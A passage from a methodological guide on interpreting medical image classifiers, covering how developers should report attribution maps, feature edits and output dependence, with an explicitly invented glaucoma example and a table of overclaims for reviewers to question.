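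Both projects studied transformers, so their results may not carry over to convolutional networks. A sparse autoencoder can also analyse the feature maps of a convolutional network, but the developer would have to check again whether the names given to the features are accurate and whether the network relies on those features.

### What to report and what to refuse to infer

A developer's report should keep separate the evidence for which region the map highlights, which feature in that region the network uses, and how much the network's output depends on that feature. For the region, it should name the attribution method, layer and class score, and state how many scans the developer examined and how they were chosen. For the feature, it should describe the edits made within the region and the controls. For dependence, it should give the change in the scores and the number of diagnoses that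 changed. The report should also present results by scanner, hospital and patient group beside the maps, because a cue that covers the whole image may be visible only in those results.

An informative statement about the glaucoma network might be: "The map peaked on the optic disc in 430 of 500 randomly chosen test photographs. Enlarging the cup by 10% raised the log odds of glaucoma by 1.2 on average, while enlarging the disc and cup together raised them by 0.1. We did not test differences between cameras." These invented figures would support the claim that the network uses the cup. The last sentence is included so that readers know differences between cameras remain a possible shortcut.

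Reviewers should ask for more evidence before accepting any of these inferences:

| Reported result | Inference to refuse | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| The map covers the lesion | The network recognises the disease | Edits that change the clinical sign but not other features of the lesion |
| The map leaves the border blank | The border has no effect | Replacement of the border, with controls |
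| An agent labels an internal feature "padding" | The diagnosis depends on padding | Suppression of that feature alone |
| Clinicians find the maps convincing | Clinicians will catch the network's errors | A trial that includes wrong and biased advice |
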